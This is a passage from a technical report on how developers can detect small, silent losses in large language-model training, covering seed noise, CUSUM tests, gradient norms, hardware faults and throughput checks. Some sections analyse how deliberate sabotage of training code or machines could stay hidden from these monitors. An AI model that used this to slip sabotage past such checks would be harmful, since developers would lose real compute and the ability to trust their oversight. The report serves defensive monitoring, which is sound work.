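runs in each group. With s = 0.001 nats, a rise of 0.003 nats takes 2 runs per group, and a rise of 0.0003 takes about 137. Because the ratio enters as a square, catching a degradation one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs.

The formula assumes the developer already knows s. If the developer has to estimate s from the same few runs, two runs per group are too few, and the first comparison needs three per group. Comparing one production run with several baselines needs a different calculation, because averaging doesn't reduce the noise in a single run.

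An s measured on small models, where repeated runs are practical, cannot be meaningfully combined with a d from the large model that needs protection, because both quantities change with scale. In the worked example with 70 billion parameters, losing 1 percent of the compute adds 0.0003 nats, and combining that with a spread of 0.001 gives the 137 runs. For Hu's 360-million-parameter model at the shortest training length, losing 1 percent of the steps adds about 0.0009 nats and the spread is 0.0012. Because these two values come from the same model, they can be combined, and they give 22 runs per group. By the same calculation, one run per group is enough to catch a loss of 10 percent of the steps in that model.

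In Hu's experiments on a 360-million-parameter model, three runs with a change and three without were enough to detect damage equivalent to a few percent of the compute. The change, making rows perpendicular in blocks of 32, raised the loss by 0.0052 nats (95 percent interval 0.0025 to 0.0078), and the loss was higher for all three seeds. The team calculates that about 6 percent more training steps would make up the difference.

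For blocks of eight rows, the difference was 0.8 thousandths, with an interval from 4.9 thousandths better to 6.5 thousandths worse, so a degradation of six thousandths could still be present. After the longest training repeated with three seeds, the interval narrowed to between 0.3 better and 2.5 worse. For another variant, the intervals exclude improvements of more than 4.6 thousandths at 360 million parameters, 2.3 at 1.3 billion and 2.5 at 3.1 billion. A defender should instead check the largest degradation that such intervals allow, because a finding of no significant difference is reassuring only if the interval is narrow.

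The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, builds this way of thinking into its rules. Contestants try to train a small language model to a held-out loss of 3.28 nats in the shortest time. A single run could reach the target by luck, so the rules require enough logged runs to show that the average loss is at or below 3.28, with at most a 1 percent chance that a recipe whose true average is above the target would pass. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 0.001, the average has to be about 0.0009 nats below the target. The person who changes the code has to show that it still meets the target, and a noisy result counts against the change. A company could apply the same rule to its own training code. The contest has waived the test for changes that only make the system faster, but a company should avoid that exemption because the silent faults in this report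 mostly arose in code of that kind.

### Gaps that developers accept

Developers often knowingly make changes that raise the loss slightly, usually to make training cheaper. Most of the increases they have accepted are larger than the variation between random seeds in Hu's runs.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for its V3 model in FP8, an 8-bit number format, instead of the usual 16-bit one. It first trained two smaller models both ways on about a trillion tokens. In its 2024 technical report, DeepSeek wrote that the losses stayed within 0.25 percent of each other and attributed a gap of that size to randomness. Whether randomness explains such a gap depends on the training recipe. On a loss of 2.46 nats, the level of Hu's small models, 0.25 percent is 0.006 nats, or nearly seven of their standard deviations. In a recipe as noisy as Kim's, two runs could easily differ by that much. In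 the conversion table, a 0.25 percent rise in loss corresponds to 16 percent of the compute.

NVIDIA used a 4-bit format, NVFP4, to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Its 2025 report compares the run with one in FP8. The NVFP4 run's loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the training, and the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5 percent toward the end. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a 1.5 percent rise in loss corresponds to losing about 62 percent of the compute under the standard law, and about a third under the version with the lower floor. Yet on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. A single benchmark is too noisy to show that the models are equally capable, but the result helps explain why a developer would accept the gap.

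Switching software can have a similar effect. The AuroraGPT project, which trains models for science at Argonne National Laboratory, accepted a loss difference of about 0.02 when it changed its training framework. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a difference of that size corresponds to half the compute.

A gap in loss may also go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues examined the published code for two training methods, POET and Pion, whose developers had reported lower losses than AdamW, the standard optimizer. In both cases the AdamW runs stored their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so rounding could erase small updates. When Hu's team stored the weights in 32 bits, the AdamW loss fell by 0.149 nats in a model with 130 million parameters and by about 0.08 nats in one with 1.3 billion. POET's advantage over AdamW shrank from 0.031 nats to 0.009,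 and Pion's loss was now 0.095 nats higher than AdamW's.

This penalty was roughly a hundred or more times the seed noise in Hu's small models, but repeats with new seeds would have shared it, just as SmolLM3's small experiments shared the seeding bug. Someone discovered it by running the other number format alongside. An accepted gap between formats can also hide a second fault. If a developer expects a new format to raise the loss by up to 1 percent, a bug that adds half a percent can look like an effect of the format. A developer that has measured the format's effect with several seeds and at several sizes can predict it for the next run and investigate any excess.

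### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, measurements of run-to-run noise are scarcer, and they concern rewards instead of next-token loss. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the share of held-out problems a model solves as training continues. They repeated one recipe three times and estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 for the level at which the curve flattens out, so two honest runs could appear to be heading for final success rates a couple of percentage points apart.

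If that margin equals about two standard deviations, s is one percentage point. Under the two-group formula, detecting a one-point drop then requires 13 runs per group, and detecting a four-point drop requires one run per group.

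## What the loss and gradient records of one run can show

Most large training runs are never repeated, so an engineer can only compare a run with its own past. The engineer looks for a point where the loss or gradient norm starts behaving differently. The smallest change the engineer can detect depends on how much these values fluctuate from step to step and on whether the record includes a period before the degradation began.

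### Scatter between batches

The batch size gives a rough idea of how much the training loss fluctuates from batch to batch. Hugging Face's model announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), reports batches of 2.36 million tokens in sequences of 4,096, or 576 sequences per batch. Suppose the average loss of a sequence has a standard deviation of 0.48 nats, because some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. If the sequences are unrelated, the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.48/√576, or 0.02 nats. In the 70-billion-parameter example, wasting a tenth of the compute adds 0.003 nats to the loss, about a seventh of that standard deviation, which is too little to see in the raw values.

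Averaging over n steps divides the scatter by √n, so a 200-step average like the one in ZGCM-1's plot reduces it from 0.02 to 0.0014. The difference between the average of the 200 steps before some moment and the average of the 200 steps after it has a standard deviation of 0.002, because both averages are uncertain. A jump of 0.003 is only 1.5 standard deviations. With 5,000-step averages, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.0004, and the jump stands out clearly.

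Long averages are harder to compare because the loss is already falling as the run proceeds. With SmolLM3's batch size, the 70-billion-parameter example would take about 590,000 steps. The loss law describes finished runs and is only a rough guide to the middle of one, but it suggests that over 5,000 steps the loss falls by about 0.005 nats when the run is a tenth done and by about 0.0002 nats near the end. The early fall is larger than the jump the engineer is looking for, so the engineer has to fit a trend and subtract it first, though this hardly matters late in the run.

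The amount of scatter in the loss can also reveal a fault. Hugging Face recognized the shuffling problem in SmolLM3's new data loader from the noisier loss, because a similar bug in its code had caused small spikes a few years earlier. If each group of four sequences in a batch were near-copies of one another, the batch would contain only 144 independent pieces and the scatter would double. Two hundred steps are enough to measure the standard deviation to within about 5 percent, and they took about a minute and a half in SmolLM3's training run. A fault that changes the scatter this much is therefore easy to find, even if the average loss stays the same.

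### A change-point test

An engineer who uses a moving average must choose its length in advance. A short average detects large changes quickly but misses small ones, which a long average detects late. CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this choice by adding up small deviations until their total crosses a threshold. It is one of several change-point tests, which are methods for finding when a series of measurements shifts.

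For each new measurement, the engineer subtracts the expected loss to get a deviation x, then subtracts an allowance k, which is usually half the rise worth detecting. The result goes into a running total S, which returns to zero whenever it would become negative:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k)

In a healthy run, x averages zero, so the allowance k keeps pulling S back down. If the average of x rises by more than k, S climbs, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

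In this example, each average covers 200 steps, the averages have a standard deviation of 1.4 thousandths of a nat, and the engineer wants to catch a rise of 3 thousandths. k is then 1.5 thousandths, and a threshold of 7 thousandths equals five standard deviations. The table uses made-up readings in which the true loss rises by 3 thousandths after the fifth average.

| 200-step average | Deviation x | x − k | Running total S |
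|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | +4 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | +2 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | +4 | +2.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | +1 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | +4 | +2.5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

No single reading is more than three standard deviations from zero, so an alarm set at that level for individual readings would not have gone off. CUSUM flags the change 1,000 steps after it happens, or about seven minutes at SmolLM3's speed.

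In theory, it also rarely raises a false alarm. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in roughly 190,000 averages, and SmolLM3's entire training run had only about 24,000. Real logs don't fit these assumptions exactly. Neighboring batches can resemble each other, harmless spikes occur, and the fitted trend is never quite right.

Planned changes to the training data can also trigger the test. SmolLM3's share of code rose from 12 to 15 percent after 8 trillion tokens and to 24 percent after 10 trillion. If the loss on code is 1 nat lower than on the text it replaces, the second change lowers the training loss by 0.09 nats, thirty times the rise in the table. The test needs a new baseline after each such change. Held-out loss is the better record here because it is always measured on the same text.

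### Slow drift and faults present from the start

CUSUM works so well in the table because the loss jumps, but wasted compute doesn't cause a jump. Suppose that, from the middle of the 70-billion-parameter run onward, the model learns 10 percent less from each step than it should. The loss keeps falling, but slightly more slowly. By the end, the run has wasted the equivalent of 5 percent of its tokens and its loss is 0.0014 nats too high, but that gap has opened over almost 300,000 steps.

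An average over 100,000 steps is uncertain by only 0.00006 nats, so scatter no longer hides the gap. But to notice it, the engineer has to know to within about a thousandth of a nat what loss a healthy run would have reached. A trend fitted to the run's own recent steps can't show this, because the drift adds only about 0.00002 nats over any 5,000 steps and the fitted trend absorbs it. The engineer could fit the trend only up to an earlier point and extrapolate, but detecting the gap would then depend on the extrapolation's accuracy.

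If a fault is present from the first step, the record has no fault-free stretch, so the test takes the faulty curve as its baseline. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes such a case in TRL, a widely used reinforcement learning library. An error in one line made the gradients wrong throughout every affected run, while the loss fell normally. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification of the method.

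### What the gradient norm adds and misses

A corrupted gradient can change the gradient norm at the step where the corruption happens. The loss can change only later, once the bad update has changed the weights. But the norm measures only the length of the gradient, a vector with billions of entries, and an error can change the vector a great deal without changing its length much.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the worst of 15 faulty machines produced a gradient error 5.1 percent as long as the true gradient. A random error in a space of billions of dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient, so the lengths combine as in a right triangle, and the norm rises by a factor of √(1 + 0.051²) ≈ 1.0013. That increase of about 0.1 percent would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between batches.

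**Clipping** limits the gradient norm. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies the whole gradient by τ divided by the norm, which reduces the norm to τ. The threshold for SmolLM3 was 1, so a log written after clipping can never show a value above 1, however large the spike was. A useful log has to record the norm before clipping. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if the norm is infinite, the multiplier is zero and the step discards the entire batch. The weights then move only on momentum, which the optimizer has accumulated from earlier gradients.

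**Adaptive optimizers** such as AdamW, which trained SmolLM3, rescale the gradient separately for each weight. The optimizer keeps a running average m of the weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and it moves the weight by roughly

learning rate × m/√v

If a fault doubles every gradient from some point on, the gradient norm doubles too, but the fault does almost no harm. Both m and √v soon double as well, so the updates are the same as before.

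A brief spike can do the reverse. Take a weight whose gradient has been steady at 1, and let one corrupted gradient of 100 through without clipping. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, v jumps from 1 to about 11. Once the momentum from the spike has faded, the weight moves at about a third of its normal speed, and 1,000 steps later it still moves at less than half. The gradient norm has long since returned to normal. (SmolLM3's optimizer had a shorter memory, and the same weight would have nearly recovered after about 150 steps.)

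Averaging gradients over machines hides small errors in any one of them. SmolLM3's 384 GPUs held 192 copies of the model, two GPUs to a copy, and each step used the average of the copies' gradients. An error in one copy is therefore 192 times smaller in the average. Very large errors still show, since a single infinite value makes the average infinite. An engineer who logs each copy's gradient norm before averaging can still find a small fault in one machine. Altered training code runs on every machine, so averaging doesn't dilute the error it causes, but comparing the copies doesn't reveal the error either, because it affects every copy alike.

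The software also computes the norm before the optimizer changes any weights, so the norm can't reveal a failure like the one Wen and colleagues found, in which most updates never reached the weights.

### Faulty hardware as a test of the records

Some processors compute wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Ma and colleagues report that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3. These faults are the closest thing to a public test of whether loss and gradient records change when a run goes slightly wrong.

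The obvious alarm is a count of invalid numbers, such as infinities, which the SLAI T-Rex dashboard includes. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examined 600 million corrupted values from GPU faults, and only about 1 percent were invalid numbers, so the count may catch few of these faults. The share of faults it catches may be higher than 1 percent, however, because each fault corrupted about 24,000 values on average, and one invalid number among them could be enough to raise the alarm.

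Ma and colleagues took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the fault. On the worst machine, almost 3 percent of the values coming out of the attention layers were wrong, while on some others the team found no wrong values in that test. On 12 of the 15 faulty machines, the gradient error never exceeded 2 percent of the true gradient.

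During pretraining, the loss curves of all 15 faulty machines were practically identical to the healthy machine's, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. On most machines the drift happened at a similar rate, however frequent or severe the errors were. One machine made no errors until step 450, and its weights then drifted as well. Small differences grow in the same way between runs with different seeds, so the distance between two sets of weights shows that something differed but is weak evidence of harm.

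The team then fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers changed no more than they did with a different random seed. Some runs had large loss spikes, but training usually recovered. On one machine, the spike came near the end of training on one task, and the final model got every test question wrong. The same machine produced normal models on the other tasks for which the paper reports results.

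These results are harder to apply to a large run for two reasons. Each of these models trained entirely on a faulty machine, which makes the effects easier to see than when one machine among hundreds is bad. The measurements also suppressed some of the errors. One machine rarely failed when the team compared results after every part of the network, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. Ma and colleagues suspect that the extra checks left the processors less busy, and that these faults appear mainly under load. A heavily instrumented test run may therefore show no errors on hardware that fails in production.

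Altenbernd and colleagues instead injected errors into healthy hardware. On a single GPU, they trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in training. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, had a measurable effect on the loss. The weights ended up different in every run, as they had on the broken machines. A larger difference in weights didn't always mean a higher loss.

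The effect on the records depended on where the error occurred. Errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, did little lasting damage. Some caused small spikes in the training loss that vanished at once and looked like normal fluctuations. In one operation, they caused huge jumps in the attention logits, the scores that determine how much weight each earlier token gets. Those scores normally change smoothly, so the jumps were strong evidence of a fault. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, were far more harmful and caused nearly all the lasting rises in loss. The gradient norm, which peaked at about 2 in most runs, reached values from 100 to 10^19 and sometimes infinity.

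The loss also depended on the number of errors. Ten healthy runs of the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps, give or take 0.006. One kind of error raised the loss to 4.77 when it occurred in every tenth step and to 4.33 when it occurred in every hundredth. With a single error in the 1,000 steps, the loss was still 4.30.

The team's detector watches the size of the weight updates. After a corrupted step, the update size jumps at once, while the loss rises over the following steps, forms a bump and settles slightly above its old level. If R is the typical update in whichever group of weights is changing most, the alarm goes off when R changes from one step to the next by more than

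μ/(α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R during the warm-up at the start of training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm and α sets the sensitivity. The team chose α = 0.05. If the norm has risen by 1, R has to change by 20 times the usual amount, and if the norm has risen by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. After an alarm, the software computes the step again.

To test this, the team ran all three models for 10,000 steps with a burst of errors about once every 100 steps, a much higher rate than real hardware produces. The errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. With the detector on, all three losses returned to their healthy values. The detector raised no false alarms in healthy runs and slowed training by about 1 percent.

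The damaged runs finished at the loss healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, which is equivalent to losing 30 to 40 percent of the compute. This raised the final loss of these small, briefly trained models by roughly a tenth of a nat. In the 70-billion-parameter example, losing 34 percent of the compute adds only 0.012 nats, so the same proportional damage would raise the loss by about a tenth as much.

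The size of a loss spike is a poor guide to how much harm an error does. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into 1 percent of the training steps of two small models, then measured the largest disturbance of the loss and the gap that remained at the end. Among errors in the forward pass, many of those that disturbed the loss most had effects that faded as training went on. The largest final gaps came from errors in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the model uses, though these disturbed the loss only modestly. Because the loss is a weak signal for these errors, Xia and colleagues compute that part twice and compare the results. Their full protection scheme slows training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

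The final losses of their repeated healthy runs differed by less than 0.0005 nats in both models, but the losses at individual steps differed by up to 0.009 nats in one model and 0.003 in the other. An alarm that checks every step therefore has to allow for differences 8 to 20 times larger than a comparison of final losses does.

A deliberate fault would probably be harder to find than any of these. Hardware errors come and go, so repeating a step usually gives a different result, whereas altered code makes the same mistake both times. The update-size detector also sets its baseline during warm-up, so the baseline would include the effects of any fault already active by then. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious add-on to the software that executes a model could interfere with training, and that none of the five malware scanners tested flagged it.

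### How SmolLM3's fault came to light

SmolLM3's seeding bug was active from the first step and on every machine, yet it showed up in neither the throughput nor the loss. Benchmark scores kept rising, but more slowly than they should have. Hugging Face noticed the lag at about 1 trillion tokens because it had kept intermediate checkpoints of the smaller SmolLM2, which it had trained with a similar recipe.

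The search for the cause was short because earlier experiments had tested each change to the architecture and the data, which left the training software as the most likely cause. The most obvious difference from SmolLM2 was that the weights were split across GPUs. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's exact recipe, once with the weights split and once without. The version with split weights had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

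The engineers found the shared seed by comparing the weights of the two versions. They fixed it by adding each GPU's position in the pair to its seed, and the split and whole versions then matched in loss and in benchmark scores. As a check, the team also trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with SmolLM2's recipe and one with SmolLM3's. The larger SmolLM2 beat the original, and SmolLM3 beat both. The team found and fixed the bug less than a day after noticing the gap.

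The bug raised the loss in SmolLM3's main run, but the curve looked fine for two days because no one knew how high the loss should have been. With the example constants from the loss law, a model with 1.7 billion parameters has a loss about 0.05 nats higher than one with 3 billion. If the bug made SmolLM3 learn like the smaller model, it raised the loss by roughly that amount, which is more than fifteen times the jump that CUSUM catches in seven minutes in the table above. The estimate is rough because the constants come from another recipe and SmolLM2 trained on different data.

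Hugging Face restarted the run rather than repairing it midway, because half the weights had started badly and the team expected a repaired model to be about as good as SmolLM2 for almost twice the training compute. The reset and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours (three days on 384 GPUs and four days on 192), a sixth of what the main run used. At the run's normal speed, the discarded trillion tokens account for about 20,000 of those hours. An earlier comparison with SmolLM2 might have saved most of them, but it might also not have shown the gap, since experiments with the same bug had run for 100 billion tokens without raising suspicion.

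## Slower steps and lost machine time

Unlike SmolLM3's seeding bug, slow steps and frequent stops only waste time. If the developer has fixed the number of tokens, training produces the same model, but later and at a higher cost. If the developer has fixed the end date, the model trains on fewer tokens. This raises the final loss very little, so engineers should look for the damage in the timing records.

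### Utilization

Engineers usually express a job's speed as model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic. MFU is the share of the processors' theoretical peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs:

MFU = (sequences per batch × operations per sequence) / (seconds per step × number of GPUs × peak operations per second of one GPU)

NVIDIA's instructions for a speed test based on Llama 3.1 8B give a batch of 128 sequences, 4.74 × 10^14 operations per sequence and a step time of 11.1 seconds. The batch needs 6.07 × 10^16 operations, or 5.47 × 10^15 per second. If eight H100 GPUs share the work, each performs 6.8 × 10^14 operations per second. An H100's peak with 8-bit numbers is 19.8 × 10^14 operations per second, which gives an MFU of 35 percent. With 16-bit numbers the peak is half as high and the same speed would give an MFU of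 69 percent, so an MFU figure means little without the number format.

MFU covers only the time when the job is running. To account for lost time as well, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses the effective training time ratio, which is productive training time divided by total elapsed time. At 11.1 seconds per step, NVIDIA's test processes 94,466 tokens per second, or 245 billion in 30 days. If the job is productive for only 95 percent of that time, it processes 233 billion. If each step also takes 5 percent longer, the total falls to 222 billion.

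Every stop leaves a record, but large runs stop often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a 504-GPU cluster that trained the model Solar Open, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. If interruptions strike at random, such a count would typically vary by about 20 in either direction. There would have to be about 50 extra stops for a developer who knew the normal rate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the excess, using a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. At half an hour each, 50 stops would take up about 2 percent of the 54 days.

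### How much speed varies without tampering

The GPUs in a large job exchange results many times per step, and each exchange waits for the slowest GPU, so a single slow one can hold up thousands. Engineers call a worker that lags behind the others a straggler.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 pretraining jobs that ByteDance ran between January and May 2024 on at least 128 GPUs each. A profiler recorded when each major operation started and ended in about a tenth of the steps. To estimate how long a job would have taken without stragglers, the team gave every computation the average duration for its type and every data transfer the median, then simulated the job. Dividing the original time by this estimate gives the slowdown S, and the wasted share of machine time is 1 − 1/S.

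By this measure, 42.5 percent of the jobs ran at least 10 percent slower than they could have, and stragglers wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours. Each job in the worst tenth wasted at least 21.3 percent of its GPU-hours. The true figures may be higher, because the team discarded jobs that failed repeatedly or had unusable traces, and the study covers only 56.4 percent of the GPU-hours.

Broken machines caused most of the slowdown in only 1.7 percent of the slow jobs, though those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. More often, the engineers had divided the work unevenly. The last group of GPUs in a chain also has to compute the loss, which takes longer than an ordinary layer, and this group caused most of the slowdown in 39.3 percent of jobs. In 21.4 percent, some GPUs received longer passages of text than others. Python's garbage collection, which pauses a program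 to free memory, also stalled jobs, and the pauses grew longer as a run went on. A slow decline in throughput over several weeks may therefore come from an ordinary memory leak.

In a shared cluster, speed varies more from hour to hour. In *GREYHOUND* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues examined an Alibaba cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs in which many jobs use the same network. They weren't allowed to instrument production jobs, so they submitted identical small training jobs as probes and separately inspected a month of records from large jobs.

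| | One-machine probes | Four-machine probes | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 392 | 107 | 27 |
| GPUs per job | 4 | 8 | 512 to 1,024 |
| Jobs that slowed down | 6 | 43 | 16 |
| Average length of a slowdown | 10 minutes | 24 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average delay in finishing | 11.8% | 15.5% | 34.6% |
| Main cause | competition for the CPU | network congestion | network congestion |

The two studies describe almost opposite patterns. At ByteDance the network had capacity to spare, data transfers caused little delay, and slow jobs were slow in nearly every step: in 90 percent of steps, the slowdown was at most 6 percent above the job's overall figure. At Alibaba the slowdowns were intermittent. Part of the contrast comes from the methods. Lin and colleagues object that *Falcon* (2024), an earlier version of the Alibaba study, overlooks stragglers that affect most steps. The Alibaba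 detector looks for changes in step time and dismisses any change under 10 percent as jitter. It diagnosed 498 of 499 probes correctly, but that result doesn't show whether it would catch a slowdown of 5 percent or one present from the first step.

The most recent large measurement, *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), comes from Amazon. It describes several months of pretraining on thousands of GPUs, during which the team compared machines with one another and removed the slow ones. The average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and its "run-to-run variance" fell from 20 percent to 1 percent. The paper doesn't define that term, but it probably means relative spread. Nobody could have picked out a deliberate slowdown of 5 percent before the slow machines were removed, but afterward it would have been several times the usual variation.

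Heat causes a smaller, regular variation in throughput. Willison (2024) quotes Meta's report on Llama 3 405B, in which throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds.

### Why lost time is easier to bound than lost learning

If a fault wastes 1 percent of a job's machine time, step times rise by about 1 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the same waste raises the total loss by about 0.014 percent, so the relative change in step time is about seventy times larger.

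Every step also provides a new measurement of step time. Suppose single step times have a standard deviation of 5 percent, which is roughly what the ByteDance figures suggest. If we average the 1,000 steps before a sudden slowdown and the 1,000 steps after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.22 percent, so a slowdown of 1 percent is more than four standard deviations. At 10 seconds per step, the 1,000 steps after the slowdown take less than three hours. Congestion that lasts an hour affects many neighboring steps together and weakens the test, so a shared cluster needs longer averages.

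Timing each machine separately helps locate the cause of a slowdown, provided the log separates working time from waiting time. Wu and colleagues observed that when one GPU lags, the others wait for it and utilization drops on all of them together. To exclude this waiting, Lin and colleagues time a data transfer only from the moment its last participant starts.

The most useful difference between speed and loss is that engineers can know the right speed in advance, but not the right loss for a new model. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, and fixed workloads have known step times, such as the 11.1 seconds above or the 12.8 seconds that NVIDIA lists for its larger test based on Llama 3.1 405B. A developer with the same hardware and settings can compare its machines with these figures before a run begins, and so catch a slowdown that would be present from the first step.

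The peak speed also limits the possible damage. A job with an MFU of 35 percent can't have lost more than 65 percent of its possible speed. That limit is far too loose to be useful alone, because no real job comes near 100 percent. A reference workload that resembles the production job gives a tighter one. If the reference reaches 36 percent on the same machines, the production job is losing about 3 percent of its speed relative to the reference.

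### What still hides a slowdown

Some safeguards hide the faults they work around. Liu and colleagues report that when one of a machine's network adapters fails, the communication library sends that GPU's traffic through another adapter, and no hardware alarm goes off. In their example, each step then took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, or 3.6 percent longer. SmolLM3's expected throughput range was also 3.6 percent wide, so a job at the top of the range could have slowed by that much and stayed within it.

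Heat can slow a GPU far more than the daily variation at Meta suggests. Liu and colleagues compared four GPUs and found that one at 50°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz, while one at 77°C ran at 1.38, 28 percent slower. Dust, a weak fan or poor airflow can cause such a difference. An overheated GPU explains the slowdown, but finding one doesn't rule out that someone caused the overheating.

Operators also tolerate small slowdowns because replacing a machine takes time. According to the slides for their conference talk, Liu and colleagues monitor a slowdown below 10 percent without acting on it, act on one of about 10 percent at the next checkpoint, and replace the machine immediately at 20 percent or more. This makes sense for accidental slowdowns, but a steady 8 percent slowdown adds about a week to a 90-day run, so a team that worries about sabotage should at least find out the cause.

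Comparing machines with their peers, as Amazon does, can't detect a slowdown that affects them all equally. The ByteDance method has the same weakness, because its ideal durations are averages from the job itself. If altered code made every computation take 5 percent longer, the ideal durations would also be 5 percent longer and S would hardly change. Detecting such a slowdown requires a reference from outside the job.

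Software updates make last month's speed, the most obvious outside reference, unreliable. Lin and colleagues describe a problem in which one GPU operation needlessly held up others. It appeared and disappeared as the model and the training framework changed, and they were still looking for the cause. After an update, an engineer can't tell from the new speed alone whether the updated software is inherently slow or contains a fault.

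The best achievable speed is also unknown, and honest jobs can fall well short of it. Lablup recounts that Solar Open's developers gained 13.7 percent in speed by fixing a mismatch between number formats and 14.5 percent by skipping unnecessary padding. At ByteDance, distributing long passages more evenly raised one job's throughput by 23.9 percent. Before these fixes, the slower speed was normal, and a similar inefficiency planted from the start would have looked the same. Small tests don't reliably show how fast a larger job should run, either. Solar Open's throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when the job grew from 16 machines to 60, and the developers had to tune the software to recover it.

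### What a daily speed test would catch

A developer can remove several of these uncertainties by running the same frozen program on the same machines every day. Using the same machines matters because even GPUs of the same model perform differently. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) cites a study of five clusters in which performance varied by 8 percent on average and some GPUs took 1.5 times as long as the median. These differences are stable. *PACER* (2026) cites earlier work that found very little variation within one GPU over time. *GEM* (2026) measured three types of hardware and found that the fastest and slowest devices stayed the same as the workload changed. A machine's own past performance is therefore a much better baseline than the performance of its neighbors.

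The closest measurement of this noise comes from small desktop machines running trained models, so it may not apply to a training cluster. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) ran each of 282 tests three times. The median standard deviation of throughput was 0.4 percent of the average, and in a tenth of the tests it was 2.1 percent or more. Three runs tend to understate the true spread slightly, so 0.5 percent is a better estimate of the typical value.

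Suppose the developer has 30 clean days as a baseline and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 tests. For 80 percent power, the smallest detectable slowdown is

3.93 × s × √(1/n + 1/30)

where s is the standard deviation between daily results and n is the number of recent days averaged.

| Noise between days (s) | Slowdown caught in one day | Slowdown caught by a 7-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (typical desktop test) | 2.0% | 0.8% |
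| 1% (Amazon's cluster after cleanup, if the figure is a standard deviation) | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 2.1% (noisy desktop test) | 8.4% | 3.5% |

On well-kept machines, a daily test should catch a slowdown of 2 to 4 percent at once and one of roughly 1 to 2 percent within a week. The test should run at the same hour each day, because at random hours a daily swing of 2 percent like the one at Meta would raise the first row's one-day figure from 2.0 to about 3.4 percent. Averaging over a week doesn't remove the effect of a heat wave that lasts all week, so the developer should log temperatures and clock speeds next to the result.

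The formula also assumes a bell curve, and the desktop results had outliers that don't fit one. In seven of the 282 tests, one launch differed by 9 to 19 percent from two others that agreed closely. That is about one launch in 120, so a single daily launch would raise more false alarms than the formula allows. Taking the median of three launches removes the effect of a single slow one.

The test also uses machine time. NVIDIA's 100-step example takes 19 minutes, or 1.3 percent of a day, which is close to the waste it is meant to find. A ten-step test takes about two minutes, so running it three times a day would use 0.4 percent of the day, plus startup time. Amazon's fuller check of a machine takes one to two hours. Running it daily would use 4 to 8 percent of the machine's time, so Liu and colleagues run it only after an anomaly or a repair. A large run that already stops several times a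 day can fit a short test into those interruptions.

The program has to load the machines the way training does. Liu and colleagues found machines that passed the usual short stress tests but ran slowly in production, because those tests barely exercise the memory and the network over long periods. A few steps of real training, saved with their data and settings so they can be rerun, come closer to the real load. Even so, a small test can miss problems that appear only at larger scale. Solar Open's cluster had a storage bottleneck that never appeared in tests on two to four machines.

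A frozen program used as a daily test checks only the machines, because it doesn't contain the current training code. If the test runs as fast as before while production steps get slower, the cause is in the code, the data or something that appears only at full scale. To check an update, the engineer can time the old and new versions on the same machines on the same day, and ask whoever wrote the update to explain any slowdown before the update goes into the main run.

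## Comparing a run with its forecast

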